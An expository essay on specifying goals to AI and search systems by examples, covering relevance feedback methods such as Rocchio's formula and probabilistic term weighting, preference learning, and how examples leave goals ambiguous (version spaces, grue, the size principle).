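# Specifying what we want from AI systems by examples rather than by rules

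## Goals, rules and examples

People tell machines what they want mainly by writing rules or by showing examples and leaving the machine to work out what they have in common. An email filter can use a list of banned words, or it can learn from messages users have marked as junk. Search software has learned from examples since the 1960s, and developers now use examples to shape how chatbots answer.

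Suppose a firm wants software to pass some customer messages to a human and to answer the rest automatically. To show what it has in mind, the firm gives the system four messages that should go to a human. All four come from angry customers, and all four concern billing. The firm could mean any of these:

- pass on angry messages ("angry");
- pass on messages about billing ("billing");
- pass on messages that are angry and also about billing ("both");
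- pass on messages that are angry or about billing or both ("either").

Each of these goals fits all four messages, so the system can't use them to choose one. But the choice affects what happens when a polite customer asks about a duplicate charge. The system sends the message to a human if the goal is "billing" or "either", and handles it itself if the goal is "angry" or "both".

The *intended goal* is what the person wants, including for cases the person has not shown or thought of. Here it might be "angry", or it might be something the firm never put into words, such as catching customers who are about to leave. The *example set* is the group of cases used to convey the goal to the system, each marked as wanted, unwanted, or better than another. A *candidate goal* is any goal that fits every example so far. *Ambiguity* occurs when two or more candidate goals disagree on cases that matter.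 If the firm does mean "angry", then billing is a *confound*, a feature that appears alongside the wanted feature in the examples but is not part of the goal.

### Why people show cases at all

The firm could avoid the trouble if it could write down what it wants, but many goals are easier to recognise than to state. A manager may see at once that a human should handle a certain message and still be unable to say what all such messages have in common.

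Search researchers start from the same observation. Ruthven and Lalmas, in *A survey on the use of relevance feedback for information access systems*, note that people often struggle to express what they are looking for as a query but may be able to point to documents of the right kind. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze explain in the section *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback* of their textbook on search that it is hard to write a good query for a collection you don't know, but easy to judge a particular document once you see it. In one of the textbook's examples, a user of an image search enters "bike", clicks on four of the results, and gets a much better second page without typing anything more.

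The case from robotics is stronger, because nobody could write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. It was unclear how anyone would write a score that rewards a backflip, so a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which was better. About an hour of this was enough to train the robot. The person only had to tell a better attempt from a worse one, and did not need to be able to steer the robot through a backflip.

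In the same experiments, though, contractors working on the standard tasks first read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs. Only the software had to infer the goal from the comparisons. A verdict is also weak evidence of the goal behind it. A manager who approves of forwarding an angry message about billing may not know whether the anger or the billing decided the matter, and the system receives only the approval.

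### What people want and what they ask for

Librarians have long dealt with the gap between wanting something and saying what it is. In the 1960s Robert Taylor, then at Lehigh University, recorded long interviews with information specialists and librarians in specialist libraries, and asked how they find out what an inquirer is after. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), described four levels through which a question passes:

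1. The *visceral need* is the actual need, which the person has not expressed and may feel only as a vague dissatisfaction.
2. The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head, probably ambiguous and rambling.
3. The *formalized need* is a reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The *compromised need* is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to suit what the files can deliver.

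Inquirers tend to arrive with the compromised version of their question, and a good librarian works back from it to what they need. Taylor's interviewees told him about a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* that turned into a company proposal on commercial aviation, and a question about whether a certain place existed that turned into a search on rat repellents. Most of them thought the critical question was why the person wanted the information. Taylor found that inquirers often could not define what they wanted but could talk about why they needed it. Putting the request in writing did not solve this problem. One librarian complained that people assume a written question is clear, and said that the back-and-forth is what helps.

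Taylor's evidence was what practitioners told him. He remarked that nobody had quantitative data on these conversations, and he offered the levels as convenient points on a continuum. The levels are still useful for thinking about the firm and its four messages. An example set is also a compromised need, because the firm picks from whatever messages it has on file, and its choices may depend as much on what is in the file as on the goal.

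Modern teaching material uses a simpler form of the distinction. An *information need* is what a searcher wants to find out, and a *query* is what the searcher types. In an example from the Stanford course slides *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, someone wants to get rid of mice humanely. The information need is how to remove mice without killing them, and the query is "how trap mice alive". The searcher may misconceive the need (perhaps they should have looked up how to seal the house), or may understand the need but phrase the query badly.

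In 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin doubted that inquirers usually have a clear question for Taylor's librarian to recover. He argued that people search because they have noticed that something is missing or doesn't fit in what they know, so they generally can't specify what would put it right. He called this an "anomalous state of knowledge". In *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982), Belkin, Oddy and Brooks used this idea to criticise ordinary search software, which looks for the text that most resembles the request. They saw little reason for a request, which comes from what the searcher doesn't know, to resemble a document, which sets out what its author knows. They proposed asking people to describe their problem instead, and judged that only two of the thirty-five people in their study had needs for which matching would be the natural method. The sample was small and the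 judgement was the researchers' own, so the proportion is weak evidence, but their objection doesn't depend on it.

Both ideas are still in use. *The Pneuma Project* (2026), which is about finding data for analysis, distinguishes a user's "latent" need, often unknown to the user at first, from the "active" need, the user's current hypothesis about it. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) lists resolving anomalous states of knowledge among the things people do when they seek information from chatbots. If Belkin was right, people sometimes choose examples before they have fully worked out their goal, and they work out the rest partly by looking at what the system returns.

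### The vocabulary of search

A *document* is whatever unit the software stores and returns, such as a memo, a book chapter or, for the firm, one customer message. A *collection* is a set of documents.

A document is *relevant* if it serves the information need, whether or not it matches the query. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze illustrate this in the chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) with a person who wants to know whether red wine reduces the risk of heart attacks more than white wine does. The query might require the words wine, red, white, heart, attack and effective, but a page can contain all six and have nothing to do with health. A relevant document can also fail to match the query. In an example from the same textbook's *An example information retrieval problem*, someone interested in pipeline leaks would want a document even if it only uses the term "pipeline rupture".

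Software can compare texts by turning each one into a *vector*, a list of numbers. In *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*, Salton, Wong and Yang (1975) gave every document one number per index term, with larger numbers for terms that are more important in that document. A query becomes a vector in the same way. To measure the *similarity* of two texts, the software multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If both vectors have length one, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when the texts share no terms. The textbook's *Queries as vectors* works through the query "jealous gossip" on an index of three terms, where the query becomes (0, 0.707, 0.707). *Wuthering Heights* scores 0.509 against it, *Pride and Prejudice* 0.085 and *Sense and Sensibility* 0.074, so *Wuthering Heights* ranks first.

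The method can only detect similarity in the features someone chose to record, and in proportion to the weight they gave each one. Salton and his co-authors reported that retrieval improved by about 14 percent when they gave extra weight to terms that are frequent in one document and rare in the collection. The choice of features and weights may therefore settle what the firm's examples left open. If its four angry customers all write "invoice" but are each rude in different words, a system that counts words will detect the shared topic of billing but not the shared anger, even if the firm meant the messages as examples of anger.

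Two numbers measure how well a search went. *Precision* is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that the system returned. If a collection has 20 relevant documents and a system returns 18 documents, 8 of them relevant, precision is 8/18, or 44 percent, and recall is 8/20, or 40 percent. Plain accuracy, the share of all documents that the system sorts correctly, is a poor measure here. Usually more than 99.9 percent of a collection is irrelevant to any one need, so a system that returns nothing would score above 99.9 percent. Raising recall tends to lower precision. Returning every document, for example, guarantees full recall but very low precision. Someone browsing the web mostly wants a first page without junk, while a paralegal will accept junk in order to miss nothing. The firm's preference depends on whether it would rather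 waste staff time or lose a customer, and its four messages don't indicate which.

### The vocabulary of language models

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Prediction alone does not make it helpful. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only to predict text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as a list of quiz questions would. *Fine-tuning* turns such a model into one that answers by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material.

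The model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a vector of numbers, called an *activation*. An angry message and a calm one about the same bill produce different activations. Like Salton's document vectors, activations place texts in a space where one can measure directions and distances, but no one chose the features in advance and the individual numbers have no labels. A *steering vector* is a direction in this space, usually computed from contrasting examples, that an engineer adds to the activations to change the model's behavior.

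A *demonstration* is a sample of wanted behaviour that a model learns to imitate. The firm might write fifty example replies to angry customers and fine-tune the model on them. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) describes this as the preparatory step before developers use people's preferences.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one somebody judged better. For example, someone might prefer a reply that explains how to dispute a charge to one that only apologises. The record does not show whether either response was good. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) addresses this by rewriting a prompt when the worse of its two responses scores below a set minimum.

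These scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from many preference pairs to give any response a number. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the Bradley–Terry model as the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues also used for their clips. If two responses have scores a and b, the chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these chances to the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, most of which the people who made the comparisons never see.

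Demonstrations and comparisons differ in what people must be able to do and in the information the machine receives. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that imitation puts a greater burden on the human than feedback, which requires only the ability to judge outcomes. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which is about robots, says that a demonstration gives a broad but noisy idea of what the person wants and may leave out parts of the goal, while a comparison can resolve a specific uncertainty. Its method therefore starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons.

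The alternative to all of these is a *written specification*, a document that states in words how a model should behave. Developers also call it a model spec or a constitution. The firm's specification might include the line "Pass a message to a human if the customer disputes a charge." This rules out anger as the criterion, but somebody still has to decide whether the polite question about a duplicate charge is a dispute.

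### When a goal gets across

A goal is *conveyed* when what the system inferred agrees with the intended goal on the cases the system will meet. If customers are angry whenever they write about a bill, and only then, the four candidates never disagree and the firm loses nothing by leaving the choice open. But if the firm starts sending confusing invoices, calm customers may write about bills too, and the same four messages may no longer be enough. Whether examples suffice therefore depends on the examples, the features the system can pick up, and the messages that arrive later, which the firm may not be able to foresee.

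## How relevance feedback turns examples into a query

In *relevance feedback*, a person types a query and marks a few of the results as relevant or not relevant. The software then revises the query based on the marked documents and searches again. The method shows clearly how a machine can learn from examples, because a reader can redo its few lines of arithmetic by hand.

### Rocchio's method

J. J. Rocchio, who wrote a doctoral thesis on document retrieval at Harvard in the 1960s, began with an ideal case in which the software already knows which documents in the collection are relevant. He looked for the query that would best separate them from the rest. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze define it, in the textbook section *The underlying theory* (2008), as the query whose similarity to the relevant documents exceeds its similarity to the non-relevant ones by the most.

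Similarity here is a sum of products, so a query's average similarity to a group of documents equals its similarity to the group's average vector. The margin is therefore

q · (relevant average) − q · (non-relevant average) = q · (relevant average − non-relevant average)

where q is the query and the dot stands for that sum of products. Doubling every number in q would double the margin without changing the order of the results, so only the direction of q matters. The margin is widest when q points the same way as the difference in the last bracket. The best query is thus the relevant average minus the non-relevant average.

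A searcher who could compute this would have no need to search. Rocchio's practical version uses only the documents the user has marked, and adds the result to the original query:

new query = α × original query + β × relevant average − γ × non-relevant average

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. If a term ends up with a negative weight, the software changes it to zero.

Suppose someone wants to read about the wild animal and types "jaguar". The index has three terms, in the order (jaguar, car, cat), so the query is (1, 0, 0). The pages the user marks as relevant average (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the ones marked as not relevant average (0.6, 0.8, 0). With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.15, the sum is:

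| | jaguar | car | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × original query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| plus 0.75 × relevant average | 0.45 | 0 | 0.6 |
| minus 0.15 × non-relevant average | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Result | 1.36 | −0.12 | 0.6 |

Setting the negative weight to zero gives the new query (1.36, 0, 0.6). The user never typed "cat", but the word now counts almost half as much as "jaguar".

### Why the original query stays in

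The theory doesn't seem to use the original query, since the best query is just a difference of averages. In the example, that difference is (0, −0.8, 0.8), which gives "jaguar" no weight. The next table shows how three pages would score.

| Query | Wild jaguars (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Jaguar cars (0.6, 0.8, 0) | House cats (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Difference of averages alone | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
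| Rocchio's new query | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The original query doesn't separate the animal from the car. The difference alone does, but it ranks house cats first. Rocchio's query produces the correct ranking.

The marked pages are not a representative sample of the collection. The first search returned them because they contain "jaguar", so the word is as common in the non-relevant ones as in the relevant ones and cancels out of the difference. In the collection as a whole, nearly every non-relevant page lacks the word, which makes it very good evidence of relevance. Keeping the original query restores that evidence. *Relevance Feedback*, a set of lecture slides from Oregon Health & Science University, recommends giving the original query most of the weight when the user has judged few documents, and giving the examples more weight when the user has judged many.

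The sample also helps explain why non-relevant documents get so little weight. They too contain the user's words, so subtracting them weakens those words, and "jaguar" loses 0.09 this way in the example. Relevant pages also have a subject in common, while non-relevant ones can be about anything, such as cars, a football team or a computer program, so moving the query away from their average may not help.

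The experiments mostly agree that relevant documents should get more weight than non-relevant ones. In *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, Salton and Buckley (1990) got better results by weighting relevant documents 0.75 and non-relevant ones 0.25 than by weighting them equally or ignoring the non-relevant ones. Their best method, which E. Ide had tested in a 1969 thesis, adds the vectors of all the relevant documents to the query and subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant one. In *Query Modification and Expansion in a Network with Adaptive Architecture*, Kwok (1991) found that learning from relevant documents brought large gains on two collections, but learning from irrelevant ones was not effective. Still, a small negative weight is only a sensible default. Harman recounts in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* that Ide found some queries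 did best with relevant documents only, while others did better with negative feedback as well.

### Weighing each term as evidence

Robertson and Sparck Jones (1976), in *Relevance weighting of search terms*, started from probability instead of geometry. They asked how strongly the presence of a term suggests that a document is relevant. For any one term, let p be the share of relevant documents that contain it, and u the share of non-relevant documents that do. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out a derivation that goes roughly like this:

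1. Rank documents by their odds of being relevant, which is the probability that a document is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't. This gives the same order as ranking by probability.
2. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal a likelihood ratio times the odds that any document is relevant to the query. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding such a document among the relevant ones divided by the chance of finding it among the non-relevant ones. The other factor is the same for every document, so it can go.
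3. Assume that terms occur independently of each other within the relevant group, and likewise within the non-relevant group. Assume too that terms outside the query carry no evidence. The likelihood ratio is then a product with one factor per query term: p/u if the document contains the term and (1 − p)/(1 − u) if it doesn't.
4. Take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.
5. Subtract from every score the score of a document that contains none of the query terms. The order stays the same, and absent terms now count for zero.

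Each query term that a document does contain then adds

w = log(p/u) − log((1 − p)/(1 − u)) = log [p(1 − u) / (u(1 − p))]

So the sum of these weights is the document's log likelihood ratio, apart from a constant that is the same for all documents.

To estimate p and u, the software counts documents. Say the user has marked R documents as relevant and r of them contain the term, while n of the N documents in the whole collection contain it. Then p is r/R. If every document without a relevant mark counts as non-relevant, u is (n − r)/(N − R). Small samples cause trouble here. If all the marked documents contain "cat", then 1 − p is zero and the weight is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts:

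w = log [(r + 0.5)(N − R − n + r + 0.5) / ((n − r + 0.5)(R − r + 0.5))]

Suppose the jaguar searcher has a collection of 1,000 documents and marks four as relevant. With natural logarithms, the weights might come out like this:

| Term | Marked documents containing it | All documents containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| jaguar | 4 | 30 | 5.80 |
| cat | 4 | 20 | 6.28 |
| car | 0 | 100 | −0.01 |

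The weight for "car" is close to zero because nine in ten documents lack the word, so its absence from four marked documents is no surprise. Before the user marked anything, the formula would have given "jaguar" a weight of 3.46, based only on how rare the word is.

Robertson and Zaragoza defend counting the unmarked documents as non-relevant, even though some must be relevant. They argue that almost everything in a collection is irrelevant to a given need, whereas the documents a user has rejected are few and not typical. They also report that experiments suggest counting the whole collection gives better estimates. In the example, if the software uses only the eight judged pages, and the four rejected pages all contain "jaguar", the weight of "jaguar" is exactly zero, which is the same cancellation that spoiled the difference of averages.

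They add that changing the weights of the user's own words is not usually enough, so the software should also bring in new terms from the relevant documents. The weight w is a poor guide to which terms to add. If a photographer's surname occurs in one of the four relevant documents and nowhere else in the collection, its weight is 6.75, higher than that of "cat", but adding it would find no new documents. A better ranking multiplies w by the number of relevant documents that contain the term, which gives "cat" a score of 25.1 and the surname 6.75. Systems usually add the top ten or so terms from this ranking.

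The independence assumption is the weakest step in the derivation, because it is plainly false of ordinary language. Robertson and Zaragoza argue that similar methods work well in other fields despite it, and that the derivation needs only the weaker assumption that terms are associated to the same degree in relevant and non-relevant documents. But they grant that adding related words to the query may make the problem worse. For the firm with the four angry messages, "invoice", "charge" and "payment" would count as three separate pieces of evidence and push the results further towards billing.

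In Salton and Buckley's tests, probabilistic methods generally did somewhat worse than adding vectors. They thought this might be because probabilistic methods ignore how much weight each term had in the original query and in the documents. The gap was small for a version that treated every query term as though it had occurred in three more relevant documents, which is another way of keeping the original query. The weight that probabilistic methods give each term is still used in BM25, a widely used ranking formula, which multiplies it by a factor that adjusts for document length and grows as the term recurs in a document, but levels off.

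### Relevance models and dense vectors

A *relevance model* estimates how likely each word is to occur in a relevant document. *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (Jedidi and Lin, 2025) describes RM3, a still widely used method that mixes this estimate with the original query. If "jaguar" makes up 40 percent of the counted words in the example documents and "cat" 60 percent, an even mix with the one-word query "jaguar" gives "jaguar" a weight of 0.7 and "cat" a weight of 0.3. RM3 produces much the same kind of query as Rocchio's method. People often run it on the top search results without first judging whether those results are relevant.

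Much current search software uses *dense vectors*, in which a neural network represents each text as hundreds of numbers. Rocchio's formula also works on these vectors because it only needs averages, and taking the same difference of averages between two sets of activations is a common way to make a steering vector. But because none of the numbers stands for a particular word, nobody can tell by looking at a dense query that "cat" has been added unintentionally.

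Averages can help in dense search even when no one has judged any results. In *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing*, Claydon, Connor and Dearle (2026) studied a fast, approximate way of finding the vectors closest to a query. They showed that the query is not usually at the centre of its nearest neighbours, and that the centre is a better place to search from. Their software estimates the centre from the results so far and moves the search there, which cut the time to build the index and to answer queries by up to 40 percent. However, a query's nearest neighbours are not necessarily what the user needs.

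### How much feedback helps

Comparing the rankings from the original and revised queries on the same collection can overstate the benefit of feedback, because the revised query resembles the documents the user marked and so moves them up. In Harman's example, three relevant documents move from ranks 1, 4 and 8 to ranks 1, 2 and 4. If these are the only relevant documents, the average of the precision measured at each of them rises from 0.625 to 0.917, a gain of 47 percent, but the user gains nothing because they have already seen all three. The textbook section *Evaluation of relevance feedback strategies* puts the typical apparent gain from such a test at about 50 percent and calls it cheating. The examples have conveyed the user's goal only if the system also ranks documents correctly that the user hasn't seen.

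The usual remedy is to remove every document the user has already seen and test on the rest, the *residual collection*. Scores fall because the easiest relevant documents are gone. The textbook warns that the revised query may then look worse than the original if the original was scored on the full collection. Salton and Buckley, like most researchers since, scored both on the residual collection. Another option is to collect judgements on one set of documents and test on a second. The textbook suggests that the best test might be to time real users and see whether they find relevant documents faster with feedback than by rewriting the query.

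Salton and Buckley compared twelve feedback methods, in 72 variants, on six collections. The collections ranged from 1,033 biomedical documents with 30 queries to 12,684 documents on computing and engineering with 84 queries. For each query, they took the top 15 results of the first search, identified the relevant ones using the judgements that came with the collection rather than live users, and built one revised query. They then averaged precision at 25, 50 and 75 percent recall.

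On five of the collections, the best method raised this average by nearly 90 percent, with gains ranging from 47 to 160 percent. On the sixth, the gain was over 100 percent. The starting points were low, though. The 160 percent gain took average precision from about 0.12 to 0.30. Short queries gained most. Queries had about 9 terms in the collection with the largest gain and about 28 in the one with the smallest, which makes sense if the examples supply words that the user left out.

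Later measurements give a less even picture. In 2008 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event at which research groups test search systems on shared data, gave every group the same judged documents. Buckley and Robertson (2008), in *Relevance Feedback Track Overview*, describe the design. For each of 264 short queries, the groups ran their systems with five amounts of help:

- no judged documents;
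- one relevant document;
- three relevant and three non-relevant documents;
- ten judged documents;
- between 40 and 800 judged documents.

To make the five comparable, the organisers removed even the largest set of judged documents from all the results before scoring.

One group went from an average of 1.5 relevant documents in its top ten to 4.4, and several others gained about two. The group that did best before feedback gained nothing in its top ten, though its results improved further down the list. Many systems given the most feedback still did worse than the best systems given none. Buckley and Robertson remark that large percentage gains are easy to get from a poor starting point, and this applies to the older figures too. They also found that at most a third of the systems improved with every increase in judged documents, though most improved most of the time. The organisers couldn't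 tell how much of the unevenness came from badly tuned systems and how much from noise in the scoring, so the results don't establish how many examples are enough. The textbook recommends at least five judged documents and says a second round of feedback will probably add little.

### Searching for people by example

When Salton and Buckley wrote in 1990, hardly anyone had used relevance feedback on a large scale outside the laboratory. In *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example*, Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues (2017) describe a tool they built at LinkedIn that lets recruiters start a search from examples alone. Even experienced recruiters needed many attempts to turn a job's requirements into a good query, but they could easily name someone who would suit the job, often a member of the existing team. So the tool takes one to three "ideal candidates" and builds the query from their profiles.

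The query covers job titles, skills, companies and industries. To choose the skills, the software gives each candidate an expertise score for each skill, adds up the scores across candidates and keeps the skills with the highest totals. This is close to averaging the relevant documents in Rocchio's formula. The software also scores skills that a candidate probably has but didn't list, inferring them from which skills tend to occur together on other profiles. An odd skill on one profile, such as fundraising on a computer scientist's, gets a low score, so the software leaves it out.

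The recruiter sees the generated query and can add or delete items. These edits limit the influence of the examples, since the system has no original query or rejected candidates to do so. The designers gave up some accuracy to make the query editable, because a list of titles and skills can't capture everything about a person. To recover some of that accuracy, they also ranked results by direct similarity to the example candidates, including similarity between their careers.

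They tested the ranking on more than 2,500 live searches, with the top 100 results shuffled so that position would not sway the recruiters. A result counted as most relevant if the recruiter sent the person a message, which costs money. The new ranking scored 13.1 percent higher than LinkedIn's ranking for keyword searches on a measure that covers the first five results and gives more credit to relevant ones near the top. It scored 6.2 percent higher than a ranking trained for searches by example but without the direct comparisons. The choice of skills was less impressive in a separate test on older search logs, where the ten chosen skills distinguished the people recruiters contacted from the others in 64.5 percent of searches, compared with 59.1 percent for ten skills picked at random from the candidates' profiles.

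Ha-Thuc and colleagues also examined 100 searches that recruiters had abandoned. About two thirds had failed because of the generated query, most often because the example candidate had an unusual job title, such as "lead data werewolf". The query required a matching title, which hardly anyone else had, and the software had no similar titles to add, so an incidental detail of the example became a requirement. The other failures were in the ranking. In one recurring pattern, the example candidate was an engineer at a large company who had also founded a start-up. The query matched any engineer or founder at either company, and the software sometimes ranked the founder of the large company first because the query didn't record which title went with which company.

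### Old formulas and machine-written examples

Language models can now write the examples too. In a method called HyDE, a model writes several imaginary documents that would answer the query, and the search software uses them as feedback. Nobody judges these documents, so they convey the model's guess about what the person wants. Most such systems join the query and the generated text into one long query. Jedidi and Lin tested whether Rocchio's formula and RM3 would make better use of the same text.

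They used 14 collections, covering web search, news, finance, medicine and other subjects, and had three language models each write eight documents per query. Rocchio's formula ran with α = 1 and β = 0.75 and no negative examples. The measure was the percentage of all relevant documents that appeared in the first 20 results. These are the averages over the 14 collections, using text from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b where the method called for a model:

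| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| BM25 with no feedback | 28.8 |
| Rocchio's formula on the top search results | 30.4 |
| Query and generated text joined together | 29.5 |
| Joined, with the query repeated to balance the text | 33.3 |
| Plain average of query and generated documents | 32.5 |
| RM3 on generated documents | 33.2 |
| Rocchio's formula on generated documents | 34.7 |

Rocchio's formula did best with all three models. It beat the best way of joining text by up to 1.4 points, or 4.2 percent. In the table, it beat plain joining by 5.2 points. Both methods started from the same generated documents, so the way the software combined the examples mattered a good deal.

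Jedidi and Lin attributed the advantage to removing noise from the generated text and giving the user's own words more weight. The feedback methods remove noise by dropping words that are common throughout the collection and keeping at most 128 of the rest. Rocchio's formula, with weights of 1 for the query and 0.75 for the average of the documents, gives the query four-sevenths of the total weight, compared with one-ninth in a plain average of one query and eight documents.

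## Ambiguity: when several goals fit the same examples

Rocchio's formula turns any set of marked documents into a single query, without showing the other queries that would have fitted the same marks. To find out which goals a set of examples leaves open, one can list every goal the learner could adopt and cross out those that conflict with an example. The goals that remain are the candidate goals, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named the *version space* in the 1970s.

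A guessing game that psychologists use makes the crossing out easy to follow. A computer program produces whole numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player has to say which other numbers it would produce. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, work with a list of 33 possible rules, such as odd numbers, primes and numbers that end in 7. Suppose the program produces 16, 8, 2 and 64, in that order:

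| Number shown | Rules on the list that still fit |
|---|---|
| 16 | even numbers, squares, numbers ending in 6, multiples of 4, multiples of 8, powers of 2, powers of 4 |
| 8 | even numbers, multiples of 4, multiples of 8, powers of 2 |
| 2 | even numbers, powers of 2 |
| 64 | even numbers, powers of 2 |

The examples are certain to convey the intended goal if every remaining candidate gives the same answer as that goal in every case the learner will meet, because it then doesn't matter which candidate the learner adopts. For example, if the goal is powers of two and people will only ask about odd numbers above 1, the answer is "no" under both remaining rules. The goal is conveyed even though the learner can't tell which rule is right. If somebody asks about 10, the two rules give different answers.

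Most learners favor some candidate goals over others. Suppose a learner assigns each candidate h a probability P(h | X) given the examples X. The examples convey the goal if, for every new case, the candidates that give the answer the person wants have a total probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the amount of doubt the person will accept.

So the same four numbers can convey a goal to one learner and not to another, because the learners start with different biases. A learner that picks "powers of two" by tossing a coin also ends up with the right goal, but nobody could have relied on it to do so.

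### Why examples alone never settle the matter

Further examples help only if they fit some candidates and not others. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described two candidates that no available evidence can separate. Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Examining another thousand emeralds before the date will support both. The two statements differ about the first emerald dug up after the date, which would be green according to one and blue according to the other.

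The number game has the same problem on a larger scale. The list of 33 rules is a choice, and a rule could be any set of numbers. After four examples, 2⁹⁶ sets still fit, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Half of them contain 32, because each set that contains it can be paired with one that is identical except that it leaves 32 out. A learner that gave every set equal weight would therefore give 32, 10 and every other number it had not seen a 50% chance of belonging. After 90 examples, it would still give each of the last ten numbers a 50% chance.

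*Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, which is about how software could learn a grammar from sentences, cites a general result by David Wolpert and others that no way of generalising does better than any other without some assumption about the problem. A grammar that only lists the sentences heard so far fits them perfectly but is unlikely to cover the next one. To avoid this, the paper favours grammars that are simple in form.

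Goodman objected to simplicity as an answer because which goal is simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" sounds contrived because English already has the words "green" and "blue." Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define green, as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought that people rightly extend the terms they have long used in predictions. Teaching by example therefore works only if the learner already finds roughly the same goals natural as the teacher does.

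### The size principle

In the table above, 64 crossed out nothing. But most people would be more confident of "powers of two" after seeing it. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out an explanation based on Bayes' rule, which Padmanabhan and colleagues restate:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is the *prior*, the weight the learner gives to goal h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the chance of getting these examples if h is the goal. Suppose the program picks its numbers at random from those that obey its rule. If the rule covers |h| numbers, each has a 1/|h| chance of being picked, and the chance of n particular numbers in a row is 1/|h|ⁿ. If any of the numbers breaks the rule, the likelihood is zero.

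There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. The chance of 16, 8, 2 and 64 is 1/6⁴ if the rule is "powers of two" and 1/50⁴ if it is "even numbers", so the examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two". The ratio was only about 8 after one example, 69 after two and 579 after three. (Padmanabhan and colleagues also count 1 as a power of two, which lowers the final ratio to about 2,600.) If the rule were "even numbers", four powers of two in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this preference for smaller goals the *size principle*.

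The prior can still overturn the result. A learner that initially considered "even numbers" 10,000 times as plausible as "powers of two" would still favour it, by about 2 to 1. The learner also needs a prior that makes sets containing only the examples implausible. The set of just 2, 8, 16 and 64 is smaller than "powers of two", so the size principle favours it by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Without such a prior, the learner would memorise its examples and generalise to nothing.

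It is less certain how closely people follow the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for it in a wide range of datasets. In the number game, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that people's answers increasingly matched the smallest rule as the number of examples grew, though less strongly than an ideal Bayesian learner's would. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the same collection of human answers but measured how far the answers as a whole differed from a model's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A Bayesian model with the size principle scored 0.36, or 0.30 after they tuned it to people. A model that only checked whether each rule fitted the examples scored 0.33. Removing the prior raised the score to 0.66. On this measure, people's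 prior expectations explain more of their answers than the size principle does.

### How the examples were chosen

The figure of 4,800 to 1 depends on the numbers having been drawn from the goal. Suppose the teacher instead picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random and then labels each one as wanted or unwanted. The chance of picking 16, 8, 2 and 64 is now 1/100⁴ whatever the goal is, and both rules label all four as wanted. The ratio is 1, so the learner has no reason to prefer either rule. Four random picks will all be powers of two only about once in 77,000 tries, but that is equally unlikely under both rules, so it isn't evidence for either.

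Either assumption may be reasonable, but the teacher and the learner have to share it. If the teacher carefully picks typical cases and the learner treats them as picked blindly, the learner keeps goals that are too broad. The learner's goals end up too narrow if it reads a purpose into examples that the teacher labeled only because they were at hand. This could happen at a firm whose only messages on file come from its billing inbox.

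Relevance feedback fits neither assumption, because the user labels only pages that the first search returned, such as the pages that all contained "jaguar".

The psychologist Peter Wason created a mismatch of this kind in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two", but the rule was only that the numbers increase. The size principle makes their guess look less foolish, because an experimenter who picked an increasing triple at random would hardly ever pick 2, 4, 6.

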